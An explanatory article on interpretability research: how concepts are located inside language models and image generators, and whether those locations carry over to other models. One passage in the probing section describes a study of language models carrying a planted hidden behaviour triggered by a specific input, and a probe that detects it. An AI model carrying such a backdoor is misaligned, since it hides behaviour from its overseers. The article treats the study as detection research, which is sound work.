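# How findings about where a concept is located transfer between AI models

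## What does it mean to say where a concept is located in a neural network?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. One of its basic tasks is localization, which means finding which parts of the network carry or control a given concept. "Concept" is a loose word for any unit of information that recurs across contexts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives "a dog", "the colour red" and "words of praise" as examples. Researchers have tried to locate facts, artistic styles and a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They establish each finding only for the network they examined, but developers constantly retrain, enlarge and replace their networks, so it matters in practice whether the finding still holds for the next one. This involves several questions, because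 "where the concept is" can mean a layer number, a vector, or an entry in a long learned list.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from prompt to prompt. The intermediate results for a particular input are called activations, and a neuron is one position in a layer that holds one such number. Most work on locating concepts studies activations, which change with the prompt.

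Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then updates these vectors in two steps. In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel, each moving information from some tokens to others, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information about the noun it stands for. In the second step, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies the same transformation to each token's vector separately.

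Each step adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. After layer 10, a token's vector equals its starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to 10 have added. This makes localization much easier, because a researcher can remove one head's contribution from the sum, or swap it for another, and then run the rest of the network. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128.

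A concept can be spread across several neurons. Researchers have often found neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and one explanation is that networks pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions. Many researchers therefore look for a direction, meaning a vector v along which the activations vary as the concept gets stronger or weaker. The dot product of v with an activation measures how much of the concept is there. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that works in some settings, since some concepts seem to follow curved shapes.

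Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a model's entire residual stream, adjust every weight matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The coordinates of a direction in the residual stream therefore have meaning only relative to a particular model's weights.

### How an image generator turns text into a picture

Most work on locating concepts in image generators concerns diffusion models. During training, a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to a real picture, over perhaps a thousand steps, until only noise is left. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, compares this process to ink spreading through water. The network learns to predict the noise so that the system can subtract it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. Many systems do this on a compressed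 version of the picture to save computation. A common compressor turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 cells with four numbers in each, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

A separate network, the text encoder, converts the words of the prompt into vectors. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, fed these vectors into the image network through cross-attention layers. In such a layer, each cell of the image grid supplies a query Q, each text token supplies a key K and a value V, and the layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the number of entries in a query. That is, the layer compares each query with all the keys, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The part of the picture that is turning into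 a dog can therefore use information from the word "dog".

The image network in that system is a U-Net. Its "down" blocks shrink the grid, a "mid" block works at the coarsest resolution, and its "up" blocks enlarge the grid. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) count 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, a mixture of cross-attention, self-attention and residual layers. In self-attention layers, image cells attend to one another. A location in a U-Net therefore includes a stage, as in "the cross-attention layer of the mid-block".

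*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced this structure with a uniform stack of transformer blocks, 28 in the largest version. The model, called a diffusion transformer, cuts the compressed grid into small square patches and treats each patch as a token, like a word in a text. With patches of two cells by two, the 32-by-32 grid becomes 256 tokens. The resolution stays the same through all the blocks, so there are no down, mid or up stages.

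Their model took category labels, while later designs take full prompts and process them in different ways. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes two of these designs. PixArt-α keeps cross-attention. MMDiT uses separate weights for text and image tokens but lets all the tokens attend to one another in a joint operation. FLUX.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters, combines MMDiT blocks with blocks that join text and image into a single sequence under shared weights (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, *SHIFT*, 2026). *SeFi-Image* (2026) has the same two kinds of block and uses a language model as its text encoder. Neither FLUX.1 nor SeFi-Image has a separate cross-attention layer that researchers could identify as a concept's location.

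### Four ways to look for a concept

Causal tracing corrupts the input and then restores one component at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" to hide which building the prompt is about. They then repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activation at one token and one layer. A component's indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" with that component restored minus its probability without the restoration. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

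Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. "Layer 15, last subject token" is a location in the strict sense, an address inside one model. Location is also a matter of degree, since restoring the best single site recovers less than half of the lost probability.

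Basu and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the words "Van Gogh" in a prompt, then generated an image while copying one layer's activations from an undamaged run into the damaged one at every denoising step. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to measure whether this restored the prompt's effect on the image. Restoring the first self-attention layer of the U-Net recovered style in this test, but not objects, actions or colours.

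Probing does not change the network. A researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights form a direction. Repeating this at every layer and comparing the probes' accuracies also gives a location. Barez and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of language models with a planted hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The researchers took the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", averaged the activations for the answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no". The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance, 100% a perfect ranking), although the examples used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the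 bad behaviour.

Steering also begins with contrasting examples, but here researchers change the network's activations and observe the output. Konovalova and colleagues pair prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", run the generator on both, and average the difference in activations over the pairs to get a steering vector v. They use 20 pairs for concrete objects. During a new run, they replace the activation h with h + αv to add the concept or with h − αv to suppress it, where α sets the strength. The concept's location is the place where adding the vector works best, which is found by trial and error. For refusal in chatbots, Arditi and colleagues (2024) searched over layers and token positions in this way and kept the vector that moved the model most effectively towards or away from refusing.

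Causal tracing, probing and steering all require someone to name the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. This small extra network learns to approximate each activation h at one chosen place as a sum, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, in which the vectors d₁, d₂ and so on form a fixed dictionary and nearly all the strengths z are zero for any given input. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the strengths, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. A researcher or another language model labels the features after training. A feature that is active on sentences about bridges and almost nowhere else would be labeled "bridges".

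### Presence and use

An accurate probe shows that information about the concept is present in the activations. It does not show that later layers use that information, which may be left over from an earlier step. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, and a powerful enough probe can fit noise. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes the concern that complex probes infer features the network never uses. One safeguard, from Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real task.

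Researchers have to intervene on a model to show that it uses the information found at a location. Causal tracing and steering are interventions, and a probe can be turned into one by deleting the information it detects. For a probe with weight vector w, researchers replace the activation h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which removes the component of h along w, and check whether the model's performance suffers. A drop means that the removed information mattered to the task, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a second copy may exist elsewhere in the model.

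The features that indicate a concept's presence can differ greatly from those the model uses, as an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and took a linear probe for truth in the model. They ranked the 16,384 features twice, by how closely each aligns with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers built the rankings on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features do have some influence. But nobody could have identified the influential features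 from the probe's weights alone.

More training data does not necessarily make a probe that decodes a concept useful for intervening on it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fits ordinary least-squares probes to a toy transformer and finds that they decode the target quantity but fail when used for intervention, even if the training data covers every possible input. The paper proposes regularization, a penalty that limits the size of the probe's weights, with its strength set by how well interventions work rather than how well the probe decodes.

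An intervention shows only that changing a component changes an output on the prompts tested. A steering vector can produce the desired output by pushing the network down a path it would not normally take, and a component with a strong effect may be a small part of the whole mechanism. An alarm for hidden behaviour, like the one MacDiarmid and colleagues built, does not need even this causal evidence, because it only has to detect that the concept is present, but editing a fact or removing a style requires finding what the network uses. Different methods can also disagree about where a concept is located in the same model.

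### What can be reused in the next model

Locating a concept takes work, and each new release of a model may mean doing it again. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of Stable Diffusion with a second text encoder and a U-Net three times larger than before. Language models change even without a new release. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) notes that most deployed models undergo further training, while most studies of their internals cover a single snapshot. For image generators, the work of starting again is easy to estimate. Basu and colleagues wrote 560 test captions for style alone, and restoring each of 70 layers once per caption means generating 39,200 images. Researchers would therefore like to reuse findings from earlier models, which makes the universality hypothesis appealing. It holds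 that different models trained on similar tasks learn much the same things.

A location is the easiest thing to transfer between models. It can be a single part of the network, such as "layer 15" or "the first self-attention layer", or a list of parts when a study traces a circuit, meaning the set of heads and MLPs that together perform one task. Reusing a location requires only that the next model have a corresponding part. Two versions of the same design easily meet this requirement, but it is unclear which part of FLUX.1 would correspond to a given part of a U-Net.

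Transferring a direction requires the models to be more alike. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation it came from, so it doesn't fit a model with wider or narrower layers. If the sizes match, the numbers are still meaningful only if the two models' coordinates line up, and the rotation argument gives no reason to expect that of models trained separately. In a feature dictionary, each of the thousands of entries must meet these requirements, and its label must also remain true, so the entry for "bridges" should still be active on bridges.

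The last thing that could transfer between models is the procedure: the prompts, the kind of noise, the search over layers and the rule for choosing among the results. Reusing it saves researchers from inventing a method, but they still have to run the full search on the new model. It can succeed where the other three fail because it requires only that the same search can find the concept, even if the concept's location has changed.

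## When do two models count as having a concept in the same place?

Suppose neuron 40 in some layer of a network responds to tigers. A second network has the same design and training data, and differs only in its seed, the random starting point of training. It may recognize tigers just as well, but its neuron 40 will probably do something unrelated, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

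### Reordering neurons and heads

Two neurons are enough to show why. A small network receives two numbers about a picture, x₁ for how orange it is and x₂ for how striped it is, and computes a tiger score:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 3x₂ − 1)

score = 4h₁ + 5h₂

If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 2 and the score is 4 + 10 = 14. Suppose we swap all the weights of the two neurons, both incoming and outgoing. Neuron 1 now computes max(0, 3x₂ − 1) = 2, which is multiplied by 5, and neuron 2 computes max(0, 2x₁ − 1) = 1, which is multiplied by 4. The score is still 14, and it is unchanged for every other input too, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. But the claim "neuron 1 detects orange" is no longer true, because neuron 2 now detects it.

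Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give the general rule for reordering neurons in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a network W₂σ(W₁x), σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because σ produces the same values in the new order and P⁻¹ restores the original order. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. In networks like the tiger detector, the size of an activation is also arbitrary, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output.

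Attention heads can swap positions within a layer without changing what the model computes, so a finding such as "layer 3, head 1" describes a single trained model. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no intrinsic reason to expect that head to have the same function in another model, even one with the same design and training data.

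Layers, unlike attention heads, can't be reordered freely, because each one works on the output of the layer before it. A layer number is therefore more informative than a head number, but two models can still have the same concept in different layers. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), a paper on merging separately trained networks, presents two tiny networks that label a point positive when x₁ is below zero and x₂ is above zero. Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and network B does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, but the concept "x₁ is below zero" is in layer 2 of network A and layer 1 of network B. Because these networks were built by hand, they don't show how often the order differs.

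### Rotating the activation space

The neurons inside a layer can only be reordered and rescaled, because σ acts on each one separately. No such function acts on individual entries of the residual stream, so the whole stream can be rotated, as the previous section mentioned. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on this. It multiplies one block's output by an orthogonal matrix Q (one that preserves lengths and angles), then multiplies by Qᵀ before the next block, so the two operations cancel.

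LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries before rescaling the vector. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer cancels out. Researchers therefore have to rewrite a model that uses LayerNorm in an equivalent form without the subtraction before they can rotate its vectors without changing its output. They can also rotate an attention head's queries and keys together without changing the head's output. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the lack of an entry-by-entry nonlinear function inside the head.

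In two dimensions, let the direction for a concept be v = (1, 0) and an activation be h = (3, 1). Their dot product is 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees counterclockwise changes v to (0, 1) and h to (−1, 3). Their dot product is still 3, so the concept is as strong as before. But the dot product of the original direction with the rotated activation is −1, so the original direction no longer measures the concept.

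All this concerns different ways of writing down a single model, and whether separately trained models end up as rotated versions of one another is an empirical question. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, an open language model with 70 million parameters, trained from different seeds. The rotations that best aligned their residual streams were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. However, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that some coordinates of the stream stand out in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

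### Five kinds of correspondence

If the numbering of parts cannot establish that two models have the same mechanism, researchers need another way to compare them. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which a finding might generalize. The approach is borrowed from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells across animals by gene expression, wiring and timing of activity.

Trott applies the list to induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier and "Harry" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". It depends on a second kind of head, which attends from each token to the one before it.

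| Axis | Example of a claim | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | All the models have heads that do job X. | Heads that fit the definition form in models of various sizes. |
| Developmental | Heads that do X form after 2 billion tokens of training. | They develop along similar courses during training. |
| Positional | Heads that do X are halfway through the layers. | They tend to be at similar relative depths. |
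| Relational | Heads that do X are in the layer right after heads that do Y. | They work with a previous-token head, by definition. |
| Configurational | Heads that do X occupy one region of weight space. | Trott cites no evidence. |

Four out of five is a good result, though the relational entry is true by definition and so adds little. Induction heads are also an easy case, because detecting repeated tokens directly helps predict the next one, and because researchers did not start with a human category and look for it in the model. "Van Gogh's style" and "refusal" are human categories, and a network has less obvious reason to represent them in the same form every time.

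Trott calls functional agreement "probably the only strictly necessary axis". Two heads can be the same mechanism even if they form at different times and in different layers, but they must do the same job, and being at the same depth is not enough. Similarly, different organisms often evolve different solutions to the same problem.

One might object that function is also sufficient, which would make the other four axes superfluous. Trott concedes that the other axes aren't needed to establish that two parts do the same thing, but argues that they add information. If a mechanism forms earlier in one model than in another, researchers can try to relate the difference to the models' sizes. Agreement on several axes also makes it more credible that two mechanisms are the same. Trott's experiment on previous-token heads found close agreement in when these heads form, but much less in where they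 form.

The objection also fails for a more practical reason, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse a finding. A location transfers between two models only if they have positional agreement, and a direction transfers only if they have configurational agreement. Functional agreement is enough only for reusing the search procedure, and it has to mean more than matching outputs. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, with one relying on brittle shortcuts.

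### The universality hypothesis

Models that differ only in their random seed give a baseline for how much agreement to expect. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four such image classifiers, with accuracies from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers showed two of the networks the same images, correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the same layer of the other, and used the correlations to pair the neurons. Some pairs were almost perfectly correlated, but 17% of neurons in the first layer and 92% in the fourth had no partner with a correlation above 0.5.

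Those percentages understate how much the networks shared. If one network used six neurons to represent human faces and the other used five, one neuron would be left without a match. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other. In the first layer, about five neurons were enough on average for a fairly accurate prediction. From the third layer on, predictions were poor, and the researchers could not explain why. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that groups of neurons can cover the same subspace even when the individual neurons differ.

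In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) centred a research programme on universality, the claim that analogous features, and analogous circuits connecting them, form across models and tasks. They had seen curve-detecting neurons in four families of image classifier, but called their evidence anecdotal. They also explained that correlated activity is not enough to show that two neurons represent the same feature, because a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would be active on many of the same pictures despite being importantly different features.

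"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes three possible futures for the field. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look for its entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If it is partly true, some lessons would carry over and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

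Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues tested weak and strong universality on small networks whose workings they could reconstruct completely. One task was to take two ways of shuffling five objects and find the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. All the networks they examined solved such tasks with the same algorithm. They turned each shuffle into a matrix, multiplied the two matrices, and identified the shuffle that corresponded to the product. Six non-trivial families of matrices work for this task, and a network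 can use any of several combinations of them. Across 50 random seeds, most networks used two families, typically the same two, but some used more or different ones. The researchers took these results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Whether two models count as having a concept in the same place depends on what researchers treat as one unit. Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported that transformers trained to add numbers on a clock face learned one of two distinct circuits, "Clock" or "Pizza", depending on how their attention worked. Many took this as a counterexample to universality, the idea that models trained on the same task learn similar circuits. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of the original models, but grouped all the neurons that respond at the same frequency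 and studied each group's joint activity. In both models, more than 99% of the variation in a group lay in a flat disc of the same form. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but that training does not naturally produce it.

Neither form of universality implies anything about neuron or head numbers, which are arbitrary. If strong universality is true, every similarly trained model has a part that does a given job, and researchers can reuse a catalogue of one model's parts for the next model once they have matched the parts up. Similar depth is then plausible but not guaranteed, since the two hand-built networks from *Git Re-Basin* contain the same two tests in opposite order. If only weak universality is true, researchers can expect the next model to work on the same principles and can reuse their search procedure, but they have to find the components that carry the concept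 again. Chughtai and colleagues see room for a compromise, a periodic table of which each network contains only some entries. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) consider the choice between the strong and weak forms unresolved for language models.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a study traces a task to ten of a model's 144 heads, and then to ten heads in the model's next version. Six heads have the same layer and head numbers on both lists. Researchers can score the overlap by dividing these six by the 14 heads that appear on either list, which gives 0.43. This is far above chance, since two lists drawn at random would share fewer than one head on average. But the score makes sense only if the same numbers refer to corresponding heads in both models. That is a reasonable assumption for two checkpoints of one training run, or for a model and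 its fine-tuned copy, but not for models trained from different seeds. The score can still mislead when the numbers correspond. It drops if another head takes over a job, even though the model still does that job, and it does not change if a head stays on the list but its role changes. The score also depends on the cut-off researchers use for including a head.

Relative depth allows comparisons between models of different sizes. Layer 12 of 24 and layer 24 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.5. This measure is imprecise because unrelated mechanisms can share a depth, and a mechanism that extends over many layers has no single depth.

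A third approach is to match parts by what they do and then score how similar the matched parts are. Bali and colleagues give two models the same prompts and record each head's attention pattern, meaning how much each token attends to every other. For each head in the first model, they compute the cosine similarity with every head in the same layer of the second and keep the highest value, so the order of the heads makes no difference. However, an attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, not what it copies, so two heads with the same pattern may contribute different things. Taking the best of many candidates also inflates the score. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, similarity rose slightly because there were more candidates. Feature dictionaries need matching too, because the entries of two dictionaries have no correspondence in advance, as *What,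 Where, and How* (2026) notes in a comparison of models that process computer code.

Some similarity scores avoid matching. For every pair of inputs, researchers take the dot product of the two activations within one model, which gives a table of how similarly the model represents those inputs. They do the same in the other model and compare the tables. Reordering or rotating the activations leaves every dot product unchanged, which makes the method attractive for separately trained networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score, works this way.

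However, such a table can change while the network's function stays the same. If the tiger detector gains a third neuron that responds to brightness but has an outgoing weight of zero, the table changes and the tiger score doesn't. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer. They found pairs that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables, as well as pairs with highly correlated tables that compute different functions. The more surplus neurons a network has, the more its table can vary. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the version of the network with the smallest weights removes this ambiguity, so the table can be informative. Unless those conditions hold, a high or low correlation between two networks'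 tables is weak evidence about whether they compute the same function.

The most direct test is to use the finding in the second model and measure how much of its function survives. If a probe has an AUROC of 95% in its own model and 77% in the next, it has kept 27 of its 45 points above chance, or 60%. McCann's experiments show that dictionaries can look similar and still fail this test. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on models with different seeds and found that 98% of the dictionary vectors from one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.5. But when McCann applied one model's autoencoder to the other model's activations, it reconstructed them worse than a constant average would have. After a single fitted rotation of the activations, it worked almost as well as in its own model. Both models were very small, and the high match is puzzling because a rotation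 that large should also have turned the dictionary vectors. Even so, the similarity score did not predict whether the autoencoder would work in the other model.

A failed transfer is ambiguous for the same reason. Before the rotation, the second model could have seemed to lack the first model's features, but the autoencoder was only using the wrong coordinates. A fair test of a transferred steering vector therefore compares it with both a vector made in the new model and a random vector of the same length.

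## Do locations found in one U-Net image generator hold in the next?

In 2023 and 2024, one research group ran the same searches for concept locations on several models from Stable Diffusion and its relatives, which allows a rough test of whether the locations hold from one model to the next. OpenJourney is a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it has the same design and started from the same weights. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net but was trained separately and uses a different text encoder. SD-XL has a far larger U-Net and two text encoders. DeepFloyd, another open U-Net generator, uses the text encoder from the language model T5 instead of CLIP's.

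### One site in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues first traced concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has the same design as 1.5. Restoring any one of many layers in its U-Net could bring a concept back. Most of these layers were in the up-blocks, and the set differed between objects, styles, colours and actions. The cross-attention layers mostly had no such effect.

The result was much simpler in the text encoder, which has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP. Only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the concept's name, brought the concept back, and it did so for all four kinds of concept. Rewriting a single weight matrix in that layer removed Van Gogh's style from the model's pictures. The same edit in later self-attention layers left the pictures largely unchanged.

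An appendix to the 2023 paper reports the same location in Stable Diffusion 2.1, in the first layer of the CLIP encoder, although that model's encoder has 46 layers and the earlier one has 24. The layer number didn't need adjusting for the deeper encoder because the first layers of the two encoders correspond.

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Basu, Rezaei and colleagues extended the tracing to SD-XL and DeepFloyd and did not find the single site again. No single layer of either model's text encoding could restore the concept. In the U-Nets, only about 5% of SD-XL's layers had an effect, and none of DeepFloyd's had a strong one.

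The researchers conclude that a single site arises only when a generator uses one CLIP encoder on its own. That fits all the models they traced, but the SD-XL result has another possible explanation. One of SD-XL's two encoders is a CLIP model of the same type as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Tracing restores one layer at a time, so if the noise enters both encoders, restoring the right layer in one still leaves the other passing on a damaged prompt. Each encoder could have its own single site and the test would miss both. Restoring the first layer of both encoders at once would distinguish between these explanations.

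### How LocoGen works

Since causal tracing no longer gave a usable location, Basu and colleagues developed another method, LocoGen. It adds no noise. It gives a few cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest and checks whether the concept disappears from the picture. For Van Gogh's style, the steps are:

1. Write a set of prompts with the concept, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", and a matching set without it, in which the house is just a painting.
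2. Choose m adjacent cross-attention layers. These layers compute their keys and values from the prompt without Van Gogh, and all the others use the original prompt.
3. Generate a picture for each pair of prompts, use CLIP to score how well it matches the original prompt, and average the scores.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat. A model with M cross-attention layers has M − m + 1 windows.
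5. Choose the window with the lowest average score, because the style has faded most there.

The method changes slightly for facts. For "President of the United States", the researchers give each window the prompt "Joe Biden" and choose the one whose pictures best match it. They look for the smallest m at which some window passes a threshold.

LocoGen considers only adjacent layers, which keeps the search manageable. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so a window of five has 66 possible positions, whereas there are about 12 million ways to pick any five layers. However, LocoGen cannot find a concept whose control is split between distant layers. It also cannot find one controlled outside the cross-attention layers, which is where the 2023 tracing had found most of its effects. Tracing tests whether one intact layer can make up for a damaged prompt, while LocoGen tests whether changing the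 prompt in a few layers is enough to lose the concept.

### The locations in five models

The table gives the first layer of each window, with its relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Window width | Objects | Facts | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 | 6 (0.38) | 6 (0.38) | 8 (0.50) |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 2 | 6 (0.38) | 6 (0.38) | 8 (0.50) |
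| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 3 | 8 (0.50) | 7 (0.44) | 8 (0.50) |
| SD-XL | 70 | 5 | 15 (0.21) | 45 (0.64) | 45 (0.64) |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 3 | depends on the prompt | 6 (0.27) or 12 (0.55) | 12 (0.55) or 16 (0.73) |

The widths come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives a width of 2 for style in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3 for both style and facts in SD-XL. A figure caption instead gives 5 for facts in SD-XL. The researchers first chose the width for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then searched for widths near the same share of layers in the other models, so the widths are not independent findings.

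In DeepFloyd, two concepts of the same kind can have different locations. Layer 6 controls who appears as the British monarch, and layer 12 controls who appears as the US president. Van Gogh's style is at layer 12 and Monet's is at layer 16. In the other four models, the monarch and the president share a location, and so do the two painters' styles. It therefore makes sense to look for a single location for style in Stable Diffusion, but not in DeepFloyd.

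Among the other models, all the layer numbers carry over only from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to OpenJourney. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, style is still at layer 8. The windows for facts are layers 6–7 in one model and 7–9 in the other, so they share only layer 7, and the windows for objects don't overlap. None of the layer numbers from these smaller models applies in SD-XL.

Concepts don't keep the same relative depth from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SD-XL. If they did, objects and facts would be at about layer 26 in SD-XL and style at layer 35. LocoGen finds objects at about layer 15 and both facts and style at about layer 45. Each location is at least 10 layers from the predicted one, and the window is only five layers wide. Facts also share a window with style in SD-XL, but with objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

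Locating a concept by U-Net stage is less precise than using layer numbers, but it transfers better between models, at least for style. *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance* (2023) describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as having six cross-attention layers on the way down, one in the middle and nine on the way up. The window for objects and facts includes the middle layer, and the window for style is in the first up-block that has attention. SD-XL has 24 cross-attention layers on the way down, 10 in the middle and 36 on the way up. If its layers are numbered in the same order, its style window is also in the first up-block with attention, but its object window is on the down side. Van Gogh's style is in the corresponding block of DeepFloyd, though Monet's is one block later.

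Other work also links style to the up-blocks. *InstantStyle* (2024), which presents a method for copying the style of a reference picture, cites an experiment with swapped self-attention in which the up-blocks conveyed style, while the middle and down-blocks let the picture's content leak through. But a stage can contain many layers. The first up-block of SD-XL has 30 of the 70 cross-attention layers, so a window placed at random would often fall inside it. Knowing the stage would give a researcher a sensible place to start in a new U-Net, but they would still have to search for the layers.

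### Design or inherited weights?

OpenJourney's developers fine-tuned it on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator. All three locations in OpenJourney match those in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training or fine-tuning data.

One fine-tuned model can't show that architecture determines where a concept is located, because OpenJourney inherited its parent's weights as well as its architecture. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the layers that controlled style before would probably still control it afterwards, whatever the original reason. The table also contains a counterexample. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have similar U-Nets, but the location of objects moves from layer 6 to layer 8.

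The researchers suggest that the different text encoders may explain this shift. They may be right, but the two models also differ in their training runs, and a new seed alone might move a location by a layer or two. Testing the seed's effect would require two generators with the same design, data and encoder but different seeds, and testing the data's effect would require a third trained from scratch on other pictures. Without these comparisons, the safest conclusion is that locations held after one fine-tuning and partly held after one retraining.

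### How much the located layers control

Five evaluators also checked LocoGen's choices by looking at 132 pairs of pictures, 33 from each model except DeepFloyd. Each pair had an original and a version made with the altered prompt in the chosen layers. The evaluators rated how much the concept had disappeared or changed, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

The paper reports that 92.58% of the ratings confirmed the location, but any rating above 1 counted as confirmation. That is 611 of 660 ratings. Only 53% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The results also vary a great deal between kinds of concept:

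| Concept | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 100% | 87% | 59% |
| Objects | 92% | 62% | 39% |
| Style | 90% | 38% | 14% |

So the concept whose location moved least between models is also the one least completely controlled by the layers where it was found. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the weakest results, with 13% of its ratings at 5, compared with 33% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 39% for OpenJourney. Because the evaluators compared each altered picture only with its original, their ratings show that the chosen layers matter, but the only evidence that other windows matter less comes from the CLIP scores.

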